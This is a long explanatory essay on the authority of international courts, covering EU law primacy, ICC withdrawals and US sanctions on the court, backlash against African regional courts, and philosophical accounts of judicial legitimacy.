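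This procedure became powerful because of a Dutch tax case. In 1960 the company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany and had to pay a duty of 8%, up from 3%. It objected that the treaty founding the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, prohibited such increases. A Dutch tribunal asked whether a company could rely on that prohibition in court. The governments that submitted arguments said it could not, but in 1963 the judges in Luxembourg held that it could, because the prohibition had direct effect. A year later they added that Community law prevails over conflicting national law.

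Companies and individuals could now enforce the treaty against their own governments in national courts. These cases ended in ordinary national judgments, so a government that ignored one would be defying its own judges. Karen Alter has argued that lower courts also had a reason to cooperate, because referring a case to the international court let them challenge national laws and precedents that they could not overturn alone.

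The partnership between the EU court and national courts works only if national judges accept the EU court's rulings. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has long held that the EU has only the powers its members gave it, and that German judges may check whether an EU institution has clearly exceeded them. The EU court considers itself the only court that can declare an EU act invalid. The two courts therefore disagree about who decides the limits of the EU's powers, a familiar problem when authority is delegated.

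In 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB) began buying large amounts of government bonds to raise inflation. A group of Germans complained that this went beyond monetary policy, which is the ECB's responsibility, and into economic policy, which governments had mostly kept for themselves. Germany's Constitutional Court referred the question to the EU court in 2017, and the EU court approved the programme in December 2018.

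On 5 May 2020 the German judges voted seven to one against following that answer. They held that the EU court had hardly examined whether the programme's benefits justified its side effects, such as losses for savers and higher house prices. They considered the court's reasoning so poor that the ruling exceeded its powers and did not bind Germany. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part unless the ECB showed within three months that the programme was proportionate.

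The ECB said it answered only to the EU court, but it let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. In July 2020 parliament voted that the documents met the judges' demands, and the purchases continued. The Constitutional Court rejected requests for further action in April 2021. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany that June and closed them in December, after the government formally accepted the primacy of EU law and promised to use all its means to prevent a repeat. It is unclear how a government could lawfully keep that promise, since it does not control independent judges.

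Neither the German court nor the EU court withdrew its claim to have the final say. The German court had a reasonable concern, because no outside judge can correct the EU court if it lets an EU institution exceed its powers. But the German court's solution would be unworkable if all 27 members adopted it, since the same monetary policy could then be lawful in one country and void in another. The case was also a weak one for applying that solution, because if existing documents could settle the matter, the ECB had probably failed to explain itself rather than exceeded its powers.

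### What made rulings easier to enforce

| | ICJ judgments in the United States | ICSID awards | EU court answers to references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act under the treaty | The state, by means it chooses | Every member state, through its courts | The judge who asked |
| What a judge would have to do | Reopen criminal cases despite state deadlines | Treat a sum of money as a debt | Apply the answer in a case already in progress |
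| Who can start a case in a national court | Prisoners tried, and failed | The investor, in any member country | Anyone with a claim under national procedure |
| What can still prevent compliance | Inaction by Congress or a state | Immunity from execution, and EU law inside the EU | A judge who does not ask or rejects the answer |

US courts refused to enforce the ICJ's *Avena* judgment but enforce ICSID awards against Spain, so general hostility to international rulings cannot explain the difference. Article 54 of the ICSID Convention sets out what national courts must do with an award, and Congress passed a law to implement it before any of these disputes arose. Congress had passed no such law for ICJ judgments, and would have had to do so when a ruling against the United States was already unpopular.

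However, the defendants also differed. Enforcing *Avena* meant overriding the law of an American state, whereas enforcing the awards against Spain cost American taxpayers nothing. The Spanish cases show that Article 54 works well in countries that have no stake in the dispute. They are much weaker evidence that judges would enforce an expensive award against their own government.

Article 54 is also easy to apply because it covers only money. If arbitrators ordered Spain to restore its old subsidies, foreign judges would have no duty under Article 54 to enforce that order, and they would have little power over Spain's energy policy. References to the EU court can affect a much wider range of laws, because the judge who applies the answer already has power over the officials concerned. But references depend on governments obeying their courts, and on judges being willing to refer questions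 and follow the answers.

In *Medellín*, Justice Stevens suggested a compromise for countries that want to keep some political control. Congress could make ICJ judgments enforceable after a waiting period, during which it or the president could intervene. A government could still refuse to comply, but only openly and before a deadline. Under the present rule, a judgment can go unenforced because Congress does nothing.

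## Resistance, withdrawal and sanctions

A government that dislikes a ruling can refuse to carry it out, try to change the law behind it, or attack the court. Refusing to comply leaves the court free to decide the next case, while attacking the court also deprives other governments of a court they may want.

| Target | What governments do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One ruling | Refuse to carry it out, delay, or call it void | Myanmar after the genocide judgment |
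| A line of case law | Criticise it together, argue against it in later cases, or amend the treaty | The protocol that limited the EU court's ruling on pensions |
| The court itself | Leave it, shrink its jurisdiction, keep its seats empty, or punish its judges | The US veto on appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body |

In *Backlash against International Courts*, Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch (2018) distinguish two kinds of resistance, pushback and backlash. Pushback, the milder kind, is an attempt to influence the future direction of a court's case law from within the system. Backlash challenges the court's authority and leads to major changes in the institution or even to its end.

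The British dispute over prisoners' votes is a clear case of pushback. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights held that the United Kingdom could not ban all convicted prisoners from voting. Members of Parliament voted 234 to 22 in 2011 to keep the ban. The next year the British government persuaded the other members to amend the preamble of the European Convention on Human Rights to mention the "margin of appreciation", the leeway judges leave to governments. The government eventually let a small number of prisoners on temporary release vote, and the Committee of Ministers closed the case in 2018. Some British politicians wanted to leave the Convention, but the court kept all its powers.

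The distinction between pushback and backlash works less well for the WTO. The United States complained mainly about the Appellate Body's case law, which sounds like pushback, but its veto disabled the body. Defining backlash by what a government wants requires guessing at its motives, while defining it by the result excludes failed attempts to abolish a court. Recording the target and the result separately is clearer, as a comparison of three African courts shows.

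### Three African courts

*Backlash against International Courts in West, East and Southern Africa* (Alter, Gathii and Helfer, 2016) studied three courts of regional economic blocs. Each had ruled against a government on a sensitive subject, and that government then tried to weaken or abolish the court.

**West Africa.** In 2008 the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) ordered The Gambia to release Ebrima Manneh, a journalist who had disappeared after his arrest, and to pay him $100,000. A year later the court agreed to hear a case from an editor who said that Gambian agents had tortured him. The Gambia then proposed limits on the court's human rights jurisdiction, including a rule that victims must first go to their national courts. Legal experts and justice ministers from the member states rejected the proposal, so the court kept its human rights jurisdiction,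 but The Gambia never released Manneh.

In November 2006 the East African Court of Justice stopped nine Kenyans from taking their seats in the regional legislature until it had decided whether Kenya had properly elected them. Kenya tried and failed to abolish the court and remove its two Kenyan judges, but within weeks the region's presidents agreed to restructure the court. They added an appeals division and new grounds for removing judges, and gave private litigants only two months to file a case. A number of claims have since failed because they were filed too late.

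In November 2008 the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) ruled for Mike Campbell and 77 other white farmers whose land Zimbabwe had taken. It found that Zimbabwe had racially discriminated against them and denied them access to its courts. Zimbabwe refused to comply, arguing that the tribunal had never lawfully come into existence. An outside review commissioned by SADC concluded that it had. But SADC's leaders had already let judges' terms run out in 2010, and they kept the tribunal suspended. In 2012 they decided that a future tribunal would hear only disputes between states.

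Alter, Gathii and Helfer attribute the different outcomes to differences in who defended each court. In West Africa, the ECOWAS secretariat put the Gambian proposal through the normal expert and ministerial review, which gave campaign groups time to organise against it. East African leaders moved so quickly that the court's supporters could only limit the damage. In Southern Africa, the secretariat did little to protect the tribunal, and campaigners had less access to the leaders who made the decision.

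This explanation fits the events, but three cases cannot rule out other explanations. It is easier to rally support for a tortured journalist than for white landowners in a region with a history of colonial land seizure, and Zimbabwe had more influence over its neighbours than The Gambia had. The Gambia also needed other governments to approve a change to the rules, while Zimbabwe's neighbours could stop the tribunal simply by not filling its seats, a procedural difference that later mattered at the WTO.

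Suspending the Southern African Development Community (SADC) Tribunal did not cancel its rulings. In 2013 South Africa's Constitutional Court let farmers enforce the tribunal's order for legal costs against Zimbabwe, and in 2015 a Cape Town house owned by the Zimbabwean government was auctioned to pay them. The same court held in 2018 that South Africa's president had acted unconstitutionally by helping to suspend the tribunal.

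### What leaving the ICC changes

A member can leave the International Criminal Court (ICC) without anyone's permission. Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, the state sends a written notice to the UN Secretary-General, and its membership ends one year after the notice is received, unless the notice sets a later date. Until then, the state has all the duties of a member, including the duty to arrest suspects.

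After that year, the state still owes any unpaid contributions and must cooperate with investigations and trials that began while it was a member. Its withdrawal also does not affect "any matter which was already under consideration by the Court" before it left. That provision has become important in the case against Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines.

In February 2018 the ICC's prosecutor began a preliminary examination, the stage before a formal investigation, of killings in Duterte's campaign against drugs. Duterte's government gave notice of withdrawal the next month, and the Philippines left on 17 March 2019. In September 2021 the judges authorised an investigation limited to alleged crimes committed while the country was a member.

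Duterte's lawyers argued that this was too late, because no judge had the matter under consideration when the Philippines left. The objection is serious, and two of five appeal judges had accepted a similar argument from the Philippine government in 2023. In October 2025 a pre-trial chamber rejected it, holding that a preliminary examination is enough. The chamber's reading better serves the purpose of the notice period. If only a formal investigation counted, a government could escape the court's jurisdiction by leaving as soon as the prosecutor showed interest, which is roughly what Duterte tried to do.

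Rodrigo Duterte's transfer to The Hague depended on Philippine politics as well as the law. His successor as president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., at first refused to cooperate with the International Criminal Court. After the Marcos and Duterte families fell out, Philippine police arrested Duterte in March 2025 and put him on a plane to the Netherlands. The judges confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity on 23 April 2026 and scheduled his trial to open on 30 November, according to the court's president, Akane (2026), in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*.

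### Who has left and who has only given notice

Only Burundi and the Philippines had left the ICC by early December 2026. News reports often blur the difference between giving notice and leaving. In June the Associated Press (2026) wrote that Niger "has formally left" the court, though it also reported that Niger's letter had started the withdrawal process. The United Nations' *Niger : Retrait* (2026) gives 18 June 2027 as the date Niger's membership ends.

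| State | Notice | End of membership | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 27 October 2016 | 27 October 2017 | Outside the court |
| Philippines | 17 March 2018 | 17 March 2019 | Outside the court |
| Hungary | 2 June 2025 | None | Member; revoked its notice on 29 May 2026 |
| Niger | 18 June 2026 | 18 June 2027 | Member |
| Burkina Faso and Mali | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 | Members |
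| Chad | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2027 | Member |
| Venezuela | Late July 2026, by its own account | Late July 2027, if the UN received the notice then | Member |

The United Nations' *Chad* (2026) records Chad's formal notice. Venezuela's position is less certain. IANS's *Chad announces withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that Venezuela's foreign minister wrote on X that the country had informed the UN Secretary-General of its "firm and irrevocable" decision. A social media announcement has no effect under Article 127, so the withdrawal date depends on when the written notice arrived. Akane told the UN General Assembly in November that six states had given notice in the court's last reporting year and that another had since taken steps to leave. She did not name the six. Venezuela is probably one of them, but even with the other four notices from June and July, one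 state remains unidentified.

The International Criminal Court is already investigating Mali and Venezuela, so their withdrawal will not end those cases. Burkina Faso, Niger and Chad are not on the court's list of investigations. If the prosecutor opens nothing there before they leave, their governments will argue that the court had no matter under consideration. In the Burundi case, judges held that the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while a state was a member, but they had authorised that investigation two days before Burundi left.

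The Sahel states of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had also left ECOWAS in January 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The ECOWAS court had survived The Gambia's attempt to cut its powers, but it lost these three countries when they left the whole bloc. Amnesty International (2026) warned that leaving the ICC as well would put civilians there in greater danger and strengthen impunity.

### Governments that changed their minds

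Withdrawal from the International Criminal Court takes effect a year after formal notice, and a government can lose power in that time. Hungary announced its withdrawal in April 2025, during a visit by Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, whom it had a duty to arrest. A new government took office in 2026, and parliament voted to stay in the court. The United Nations' *Hungary* (2026) dates the revocation of the withdrawal to 29 May, four days before it would have taken effect.

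South Africa and The Gambia gave notice in 2016 that they would leave the International Criminal Court, then revoked it early the next year. In South Africa, a national court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval to leave. In The Gambia, the president who had ordered the withdrawal lost an election. Article 127 of the Rome Statute does not mention revocation, but nobody has seriously contested the revocations. The notice period therefore protects the court from sudden exits by elected governments. It offers less protection in the Sahel, where the military governments are unlikely to face a competitive election by June 2027.

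### The complaint of selective justice

The states that are leaving give similar reasons. Niger wrote that the court had been "misused and exploited", and Burkina Faso called it "a selective and politicized tool". Chad noted that, as of May 2026, nine of the court's 13 investigations involved African countries, as did the cases of six of the seven people in its custody. Venezuela accused the court of bias against Africa and Latin America.

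The complaint has a basis in the record. Before Duterte, everyone the ICC had put on trial was African. The ICC lists 18 situations it has investigated, including closed ones, and ten are in Africa. The first nine were all in Africa, and only one of the nine opened since 2016 is. This suggests that prosecutors have widened their attention, but trials lag years behind investigations.

The usual reply to criticism of the International Criminal Court's focus on Africa is that African governments asked for most of this work. In six of the ten African situations, governments referred their own countries to the court or accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council referred Darfur and Libya, and the prosecutor acted without a request from a government or the council only in Kenya and Burundi. Quell (2026) also notes that most of the countries in the court's early investigations had requested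 its involvement (*As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*).

Referrals by African governments themselves answer the charge that prosecutors at the International Criminal Court simply picked on Africa, but a government that refers its own country usually expects the court to pursue rebels. After Uganda's referral, judges issued warrants only for leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, although human rights organisations had also accused the Ugandan army of serious crimes. Vetoes in the Security Council protect the great powers' allies from referral, and the prosecutor dropped the American part of the Afghanistan investigation. The court has mostly reached people whom no powerful state was protecting, so the record supports a complaint about unequal power better than one about bias against Africa.

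The warrants for Vladimir Putin in 2023 and Benjamin Netanyahu in 2024 are the best evidence that the International Criminal Court is willing to be less selective about whom it pursues. They also show how much it depends on its member states to make arrests. Tomoko Akane, the court's president, reported that 32 publicly known warrants remained unexecuted, and that judges had found in March 2026 that a member state failed to arrest Putin while he was on its territory. Governments that want less selective justice could arrest such suspects themselves.

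The leaders who complain also have their own reasons to leave. Human Rights Watch notes that the three Sahel governments did not mention the growing condemnation of their own forces' atrocities. Venezuela has been under investigation since 2021 over its treatment of protesters. The complaint may still be valid, but these motives cast doubt on withdrawal as a remedy, since it removes protection from the African victims the court is supposed to serve.

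American pressure played a part too. Chad's foreign minister said a US official telephoned on 23 July 2026 to ask Chad to reconsider its membership. Chad gave notice of withdrawal four days later. The US role in Venezuela's withdrawal is less clear. US forces had captured Venezuela's former president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and the country was holding US-backed political talks when it announced its departure. But *ICC concerned after Chad, Venezuela withdraw* reports that the country's parliament had already taken steps to leave in December 2025.

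### Sanctions on judges, then on the court

The United States has never joined the ICC, so it cannot withdraw from the court or vote on its judges or budget. It can still put pressure on the court through its control over the dollar and over companies the court relies on. Donald Trump's first administration sanctioned the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, and one of her colleagues in 2020, and Joe Biden's administration lifted the sanctions the next year.

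Trump signed a new order, Executive Order 14203, in February 2025. By the end of July 2026 his administration had used it to sanction eight judges and three senior prosecution officials. It sanctioned two of the judges, Gocha Lordkipanidze of Georgia and Erdenebalsuren Damdin of Mongolia, on 18 December 2025, three days after they had voted with the majority to reject an Israeli appeal. On 18 August 2026 it added Akane, who is Japanese, and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer from Senegal (Rowe, 2026, *Rubio sanctions ICC leaders to stop court from trying 'pretend offenses'*). Half of the court's eighteen judges were then under US sanctions.

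On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself. The measures block any assets the court has under US jurisdiction and give American companies and individuals six months to end their business with it, according to *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio vowed to "end the ICC" unless it stopped threatening Americans. In July he had already announced a campaign to press members to leave, sanction organisations that work with the court and bar its staff from the United States.

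The US government says it imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court mainly because it rejects the court's jurisdiction over citizens of non-member states and considers the cases against Americans and Israelis political. It also argues that its forces are uniquely exposed because it deploys them around the world for public purposes. EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) finds this last argument less persuasive after the US military operations in Iraq in 2003 and in Venezuela and Iran in 2026.

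The ICC replied that the sanctions were an attempt to obstruct justice and that it would continue its work. It acknowledged that its survival now depends partly on its member states. Like the United States, Russia has punished ICC judges. In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced nine ICC officials in their absence to prison terms of three and a half to fifteen years.

It is hard to tell whether sanctions change what judges and prosecutors do. In 2025 the judges refused to withdraw the warrant for Netanyahu although several of their colleagues were under sanctions, which supports Alter's view that judges will accept punishment to protect their standing. The prosecutor's 2021 decision on Afghanistan suggests that sanctions may have an effect, but it came after Biden had lifted them, and the prosecutor explained it by limited resources and the greater scale of crimes by the Taliban and Islamic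 State.

### How sanctions reach a court in The Hague

Executive Order 14203 forbids Americans to provide services to anyone on the sanctions list. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) explains that foreigners who provide such services can be sanctioned too. A Dutch bank that handles the court's payroll does not have to obey American law in the Netherlands, but it needs access to dollar payments and may drop the court as a customer rather than risk losing that access.

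US sanctions have already affected individual judges at the International Criminal Court. One of them, Nicolas Guillou of France, told *Le Monde* in 2025 that American companies had closed his accounts and that a travel site had cancelled his booking for a hotel in France. Sanctions on the whole court could affect payments, software and travel for everyone who works there. The Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) quotes a court official's estimate that, at the start of 2025, more than 90% of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies. The court has since reduced that dependence, for instance by replacing Microsoft's office software with a German alternative, but the institute's sanctions expert, James Patrick Sexton, thinks a complete break is nearly impossible.

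Some effects came before the deadline. The court's members moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague because of the sanctions and US visa restrictions, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). Akane presented her annual report to the UN General Assembly by video. Campaign groups that supply evidence and represent victims also fear US retaliation, the Coalition for the International Criminal Court wrote.

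The argument that punishing a court takes many states does not account for these sanctions. One government outside the court can threaten its daily operations without persuading a single member, so a treaty that protects judges' terms and salaries does not protect them from sanctions. The members can best defend the court by securing banks, software and suppliers that the United States cannot easily cut off.

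### What Europe has done

The European Union could use its 1996 Blocking Statute, which forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign sanctions listed in its annex, as Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025) explains. The European Commission would first have to add the American order to that list. Supporters of the court want the Commission to act now, and Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, argues that it should do so before the temporary US exemption expires. The court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, complained that companies and campaign groups faced a "lack of clarity" from Brussels, as Faggionato (2026) reported in *A top ICC official urges the European Commission to act*.

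The Commission has hesitated to use the EU's blocking statute. The EU condemned the sanctions and promised "all the necessary measures", but in November its foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). On 4 December the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still would not say whether the EU would use it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. He pointed instead to diplomacy and to a recent notice for European companies that serve the court.

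The statute may well not be enough. The EU extended it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran from renewed US sanctions, but most large European companies still left Iran because they feared losing the American market more than paying a European fine. In 2021 the EU court ruled that a company may sometimes end a contract if keeping it would cause disproportionate losses. The ICC's suppliers are in a somewhat better position, since many work mainly in Europe and the Dutch government wants them to continue. The statute would at least give them a legal reason to refuse American demands.

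On 7 December the ICC's 125 members unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to eleven states, including the Netherlands, to negotiate with non-members, according to *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026). The members did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political and military leaders. The group's deadline is 7 April 2027, when the US sanctions are due to take full effect.

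## Whether consent makes a court's authority legitimate

Governments that leave a court or punish its judges often claim that it has no right to rule over them. For a member state, the usual answer is that it agreed to the court. That settles the legal question while the treaty is in force, but the moral question of legitimacy is separate. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, also distinguish it from the question of whether people believe that an institution has the right to rule. The argument from consent goes like this:

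1. A state can bind itself morally by an agreement, as a person can by a promise.
2. It made such an agreement when it joined the court's treaty.
3. The court's ruling falls within what the state agreed to.
4. The state therefore has a moral duty to obey the ruling, as well as a legal one.

Berset (2025), the secretary general of the Council of Europe, used this argument in *Alain Berset on the joint letter challenging the European Court* to defend the European Court of Human Rights against nine governments that had criticised its rulings on migration. He wrote that member states had established the court "by sovereign choice" and had all freely ratified its convention. The court is a hard case for the argument because, although its members' consent is unusually well documented, its judges openly change their interpretation of the convention over time.

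### Who promised, and how freely

The argument treats a state like a person, but the officials who make a state's promises are seldom the people who live with the results. Buchanan and Keohane point out that many governments are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights. Such a government has no legitimacy, so it can't pass any on to a court. Democracies have a milder version of the problem. Voters elect a parliament, a government signs a treaty, and judges whom few voters have heard of decide what the treaty means, so voters have very little influence by that stage.

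The best reply to the objection that a dictator cannot consent for his people is that a court's rulings mostly restrain governments. A dictator who accepts a human rights court gives up some of his power over people who never agreed to his rule, so they have little reason to object. If a democracy replaces him, the new government can leave the court or stay. The reply is weaker for treaties that also burden the public, such as trade rules that raise the price of medicines.

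One could still insist on every state's consent as a way to protect weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that this would give every tyranny a veto over useful institutions. They add that weak states usually have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than inside them.

Weak states may also consent under pressure. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a poor country can hardly stay out of the World Trade Organization (WTO) because it would lose so much. But people can make binding agreements when they have no good alternative. A patient who will die without an operation can consent to it and owe the surgeon a fee. Consent is not binding when the other side creates the danger in order to obtain it, and the founding of the WTO came close to this. The United States and the European Community withdrew from the old trade agreement after joining the new organisation,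 so a country that stayed out would have lost its treaty right to equal treatment in their markets. Denmark and Italy faced no comparable pressure to accept the Strasbourg court.

A state may also lose a lot by leaving, so it is hard to treat staying as a sign of continuing consent. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume compared citizens who remain in their country to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority merely because he would rather not jump into the sea. The reply is that states, unlike Hume's passenger, chose to join. Much of what a state loses by leaving is what other members promised it in return for its own promise, which would be of little use to them if it could withdraw without losing anything. This is a good answer to a government that joined and now regrets it, but a poor one to citizens born since then, who had no say in the decision.

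### The living instrument

Even free and democratic consent covers only what the state agreed to. For the European Court of Human Rights, the difficulty began with *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978). In 1972 Anthony Tyrer, a 15-year-old on the Isle of Man, pleaded guilty to assaulting a pupil at his school. A juvenile court sentenced him to three strokes of the birch. Two policemen held him over a table while a third beat him.

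Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits "degrading" punishment. By six votes to one, the judges decided that the birching was degrading. They described the Convention as "a living instrument" that they had to interpret "in the light of present-day conditions", and said they could not avoid being influenced by the standards of other European countries. Under this doctrine, a state can violate the Convention by continuing a practice that seemed acceptable when it joined.

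The case also shows how a government can consent for people who disagree. The Isle of Man is a British dependency with its own parliament, and its people do not vote in British elections. The United Kingdom extended the Convention to the island in 1953. Its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction there had expired by the time the case reached the court, but the British government consented again at the hearing. The island's parliament had voted 31 to 1 to keep birching for violent crimes by young males, and 31,000 of about 45,000 voters had signed a petition in favour. This support did not persuade the judges, who suggested that some supporters might consider birching a good deterrent precisely because it was degrading.

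Critics of the doctrine say that consent given in the 1950s cannot cover meanings that judges discovered later. The best reply is that states agreed to a general word and to a court with the power to interpret it. A landlord who promised in 1950 to keep a building safe must remove its asbestos, even though people thought asbestos was harmless when he made the promise. The comparison is imperfect, because scientists learned new facts about asbestos, whereas Europeans changed their moral views about birching. But the Convention's drafters could have listed the punishments they wanted to ban, and they chose a general word instead.

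This reply has a limit, because a state that accepts a judge's power to interpret "degrading" has not agreed to everything the judge might call an interpretation. If the court held that income tax was degrading, nobody could reasonably say that any member had agreed to that. Many cases fall between birching and income tax, and people can honestly disagree about whether the promise covers them.

### The letter and the declaration

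In May 2025, the leaders of nine European states published a letter asking whether the European Court of Human Rights had in some cases extended the Convention too far "as compared with the original intentions" (Danish Prime Minister's Office, 2025). Denmark and Italy started the letter, and Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined them. The leaders wrote that the court's interpretation had limited their ability to make political decisions in their own democracies and had sometimes protected "the wrong people". They wanted more freedom to expel foreigners who commit serious crimes, to monitor those they cannot deport, and to respond when hostile states push migrants across their borders.

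The Convention gives foreigners no general right to stay in a country. Judges have restricted expulsions mainly through the right to family life and the ban on inhuman treatment, which a person might face on return.

These governments' appeal to original intentions is weak. The five from central and eastern Europe ratified the Convention in the 1990s, when the living instrument doctrine was more than a decade old. The court had already blocked an extradition in 1989 and ruled against the deportation of a long-settled migrant in 1991. All nine states then agreed to compulsory jurisdiction under Protocol 11, knowing what kind of court they were accepting. The leaders also wrote that "What was once right might not be the answer of tomorrow", which is a reason to update the Convention rather than return to what its drafters meant.

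The leaders' point about democracy is stronger. Judges can move in small, individually defensible steps until they reach a rule that no parliament would have approved, and governments can amend the Convention only if every member agrees. But the leaders didn't name any ruling that they thought had gone too far, so their complaint is hard to assess. ECHR Blog's *CDDH Secretariat Publishes Possible Elements for the Chișinău Declaration on Migration* (2026) notes that critics thought the letter had little to do with the court's actual decisions on migration.

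Berset replied two days after the letter that institutions protecting fundamental rights "cannot bend to political cycles". If states chose to be bound by an independent court, they gave it authority and also gave up the right to pressure its judges. They may still argue their case before the judges, amend the treaty or leave. An open letter calling for a "conversation" comes close to such pressure, and experts told DW that it raised questions about judicial independence.

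The dispute led to a meeting of ministers in Strasbourg in December 2025 and then to the Chişinău Declaration, which all 46 members of the Council of Europe adopted by consensus on 15 May 2026. It is not legally binding. McNeil and McGrath (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the members had agreed on "a new interpretation" of the Convention in migration cases. The full text in EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation in immigration and asylum* is more cautious:

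- The ban on torture and inhuman treatment remains absolute, but the threshold for inhuman treatment must stay "high and constant".
- If national courts have properly weighed a foreigner's family life against public safety, the Strasbourg judges need strong reasons to disagree. The judges had already adopted this rule themselves.
- States may explore "return hubs" in other countries, provided that they respect the Convention.
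- The Convention is a living instrument, and states have an "unconditional obligation" to obey final judgments in their own cases.

The consent argument is stronger than it was before the letter, because the nine governments that had questioned the court's method endorsed it a year later, along with every other member. Rights groups still feared that the declaration would weaken protection for migrants. Jha (2026), in *Soft Words, Hard Borders*, argues that the declaration changes nothing in law but matters as an attempt to steer interpretation.

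Governments will probably quote the declaration to the judges, as BIICL's *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration* predicts. They can argue from the living instrument doctrine that if present-day conditions can expand a right, they can also narrow one. The judges have some reason to resist this argument, because the standards the court relied on in *Tyrer* had developed as countries changed their own penal laws, whereas governments negotiated the declaration partly to influence future rulings against themselves.

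### Raz: authority as a service

Consent gives a government that joined freely a good reason to obey, because ignoring a ruling breaks faith with the other members. It says much less about why people who never agreed should accept the result. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a different basis in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which he called the service conception. An authority is legitimate over you if you would better follow the reasons you already have by obeying it than by deciding for yourself. Applied to the Strasbourg court, the argument is:

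1. Governments already have moral reasons not to mistreat prisoners or to separate families without good cause.
2. They often judge these matters badly when the people concerned are unpopular.
3. Independent judges who see similar cases from across Europe judge them better on the whole.
4. A government will therefore treat people better if it obeys the court than if it follows its own view each time.

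The government should obey the court even when the court is wrong, as it sometimes will be, because a government that obeys only the rulings it agrees with is relying on its own judgement again. Neither consent nor an election is necessary for the court's authority to be legitimate. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, similarly argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve, even if they are undemocratic and were not created by a free and fair agreement.

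On Raz's account, a court can have more authority over some questions than over others. The Strasbourg judges may be better than a government at recognising inhuman prison conditions, but worse than a Danish judge at predicting whether a particular offender in Denmark is dangerous. This is a good argument for the leeway the court allows national authorities, and it supports part of what the nine leaders wanted.

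The philosopher Stephen Darwall has raised a serious objection to Raz's account, which is that being a better judge does not give anyone the right to command. If a financial adviser knows much better than you how to invest your savings, you may be foolish to ignore her, but you do not wrong her. The same is true of a government that ignores a wise foreign court. Raz's account explains why a government would do well to follow the Strasbourg judges, but it has more trouble explaining why they are entitled to the government's obedience when an equally wise panel of professors is not. A treaty supplies that explanation, so consent still has a role even for those who find Raz persuasive.

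### Buchanan and Keohane: a standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane begin with what judgements of legitimacy are for. States often agree that they need some institution but disagree about which one would be best or most just. If each supported only its own ideal, they would have none. They therefore need a moral standard that is lower than justice but higher than mere usefulness. The proposed standard has three parts:

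- **Consent.** Democratic states that respect rights should continue to support the institution. Without this support it is presumptively illegitimate, but the support alone is not enough.
- **Conduct.** The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed, and it must broadly follow its own procedures and goals.
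- **Openness.** It must give outsiders the information they need to check its conduct, justify its decisions publicly, and allow people to challenge its goals and the way it answers for its actions.

Openness matters because outsiders can rarely see for themselves whether an institution behaves well. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to a used-car buyer, who can reasonably assume that something is wrong if the seller will not let a mechanic inspect the car.

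The Strasbourg court does well by this standard. Its member states have just reaffirmed their support, its judges publish their reasons and dissents, and campaign groups can submit arguments. The letter and the declaration also count in its favour, since they show that governments can challenge its approach without destroying it. The International Criminal Court has more difficulty with the requirement to follow its own goals, because critics complain that it rarely reaches suspects with powerful protectors.

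The standard's main weakness is that its conditions are not weighted. Buchanan and Keohane say that an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of the conditions, and that in extreme circumstances it may be legitimate without meeting all of them. Two governments can therefore apply the standard to the same court and reach opposite conclusions, each stressing the condition that suits it. This is awkward for a standard meant to help people who disagree support the same institution. Better information would settle some of these disputes, but not those about which condition matters most.

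### Von Bogdandy and Venzke: in whose name?

Many national courts issue their judgments "in the name of the people", but international courts do not say in whose name they decide, as the article *In whose name* (2012) observes. Armin von Bogdandy and Ingo Venzke developed this point into a democratic theory in *In Whose Name?* (2014).

One argument is that consent was a plausible basis for international courts' authority when they mainly settled disputes between two states that had asked for a ruling. Today's courts also develop the law and review what governments do to their own citizens. This is an exercise of public authority, which needs democratic justification. Von Bogdandy's *The Democratic Legitimacy of International Courts* takes its model of democracy from the EU treaty, which combines representation, participation and public deliberation. On this model, it matters how judges are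 elected, who can take part in a case and how well the judges explain their decisions.

The Strasbourg court again does better than most. An assembly of members of national parliaments elects each judge from three candidates nominated by a government. Individuals, including foreigners facing deportation, can bring cases, though these foreigners usually cannot vote in the country trying to expel them. The nine leaders appealed to their "democratic mandate", but the people their policy would affect most had no part in giving it to them.

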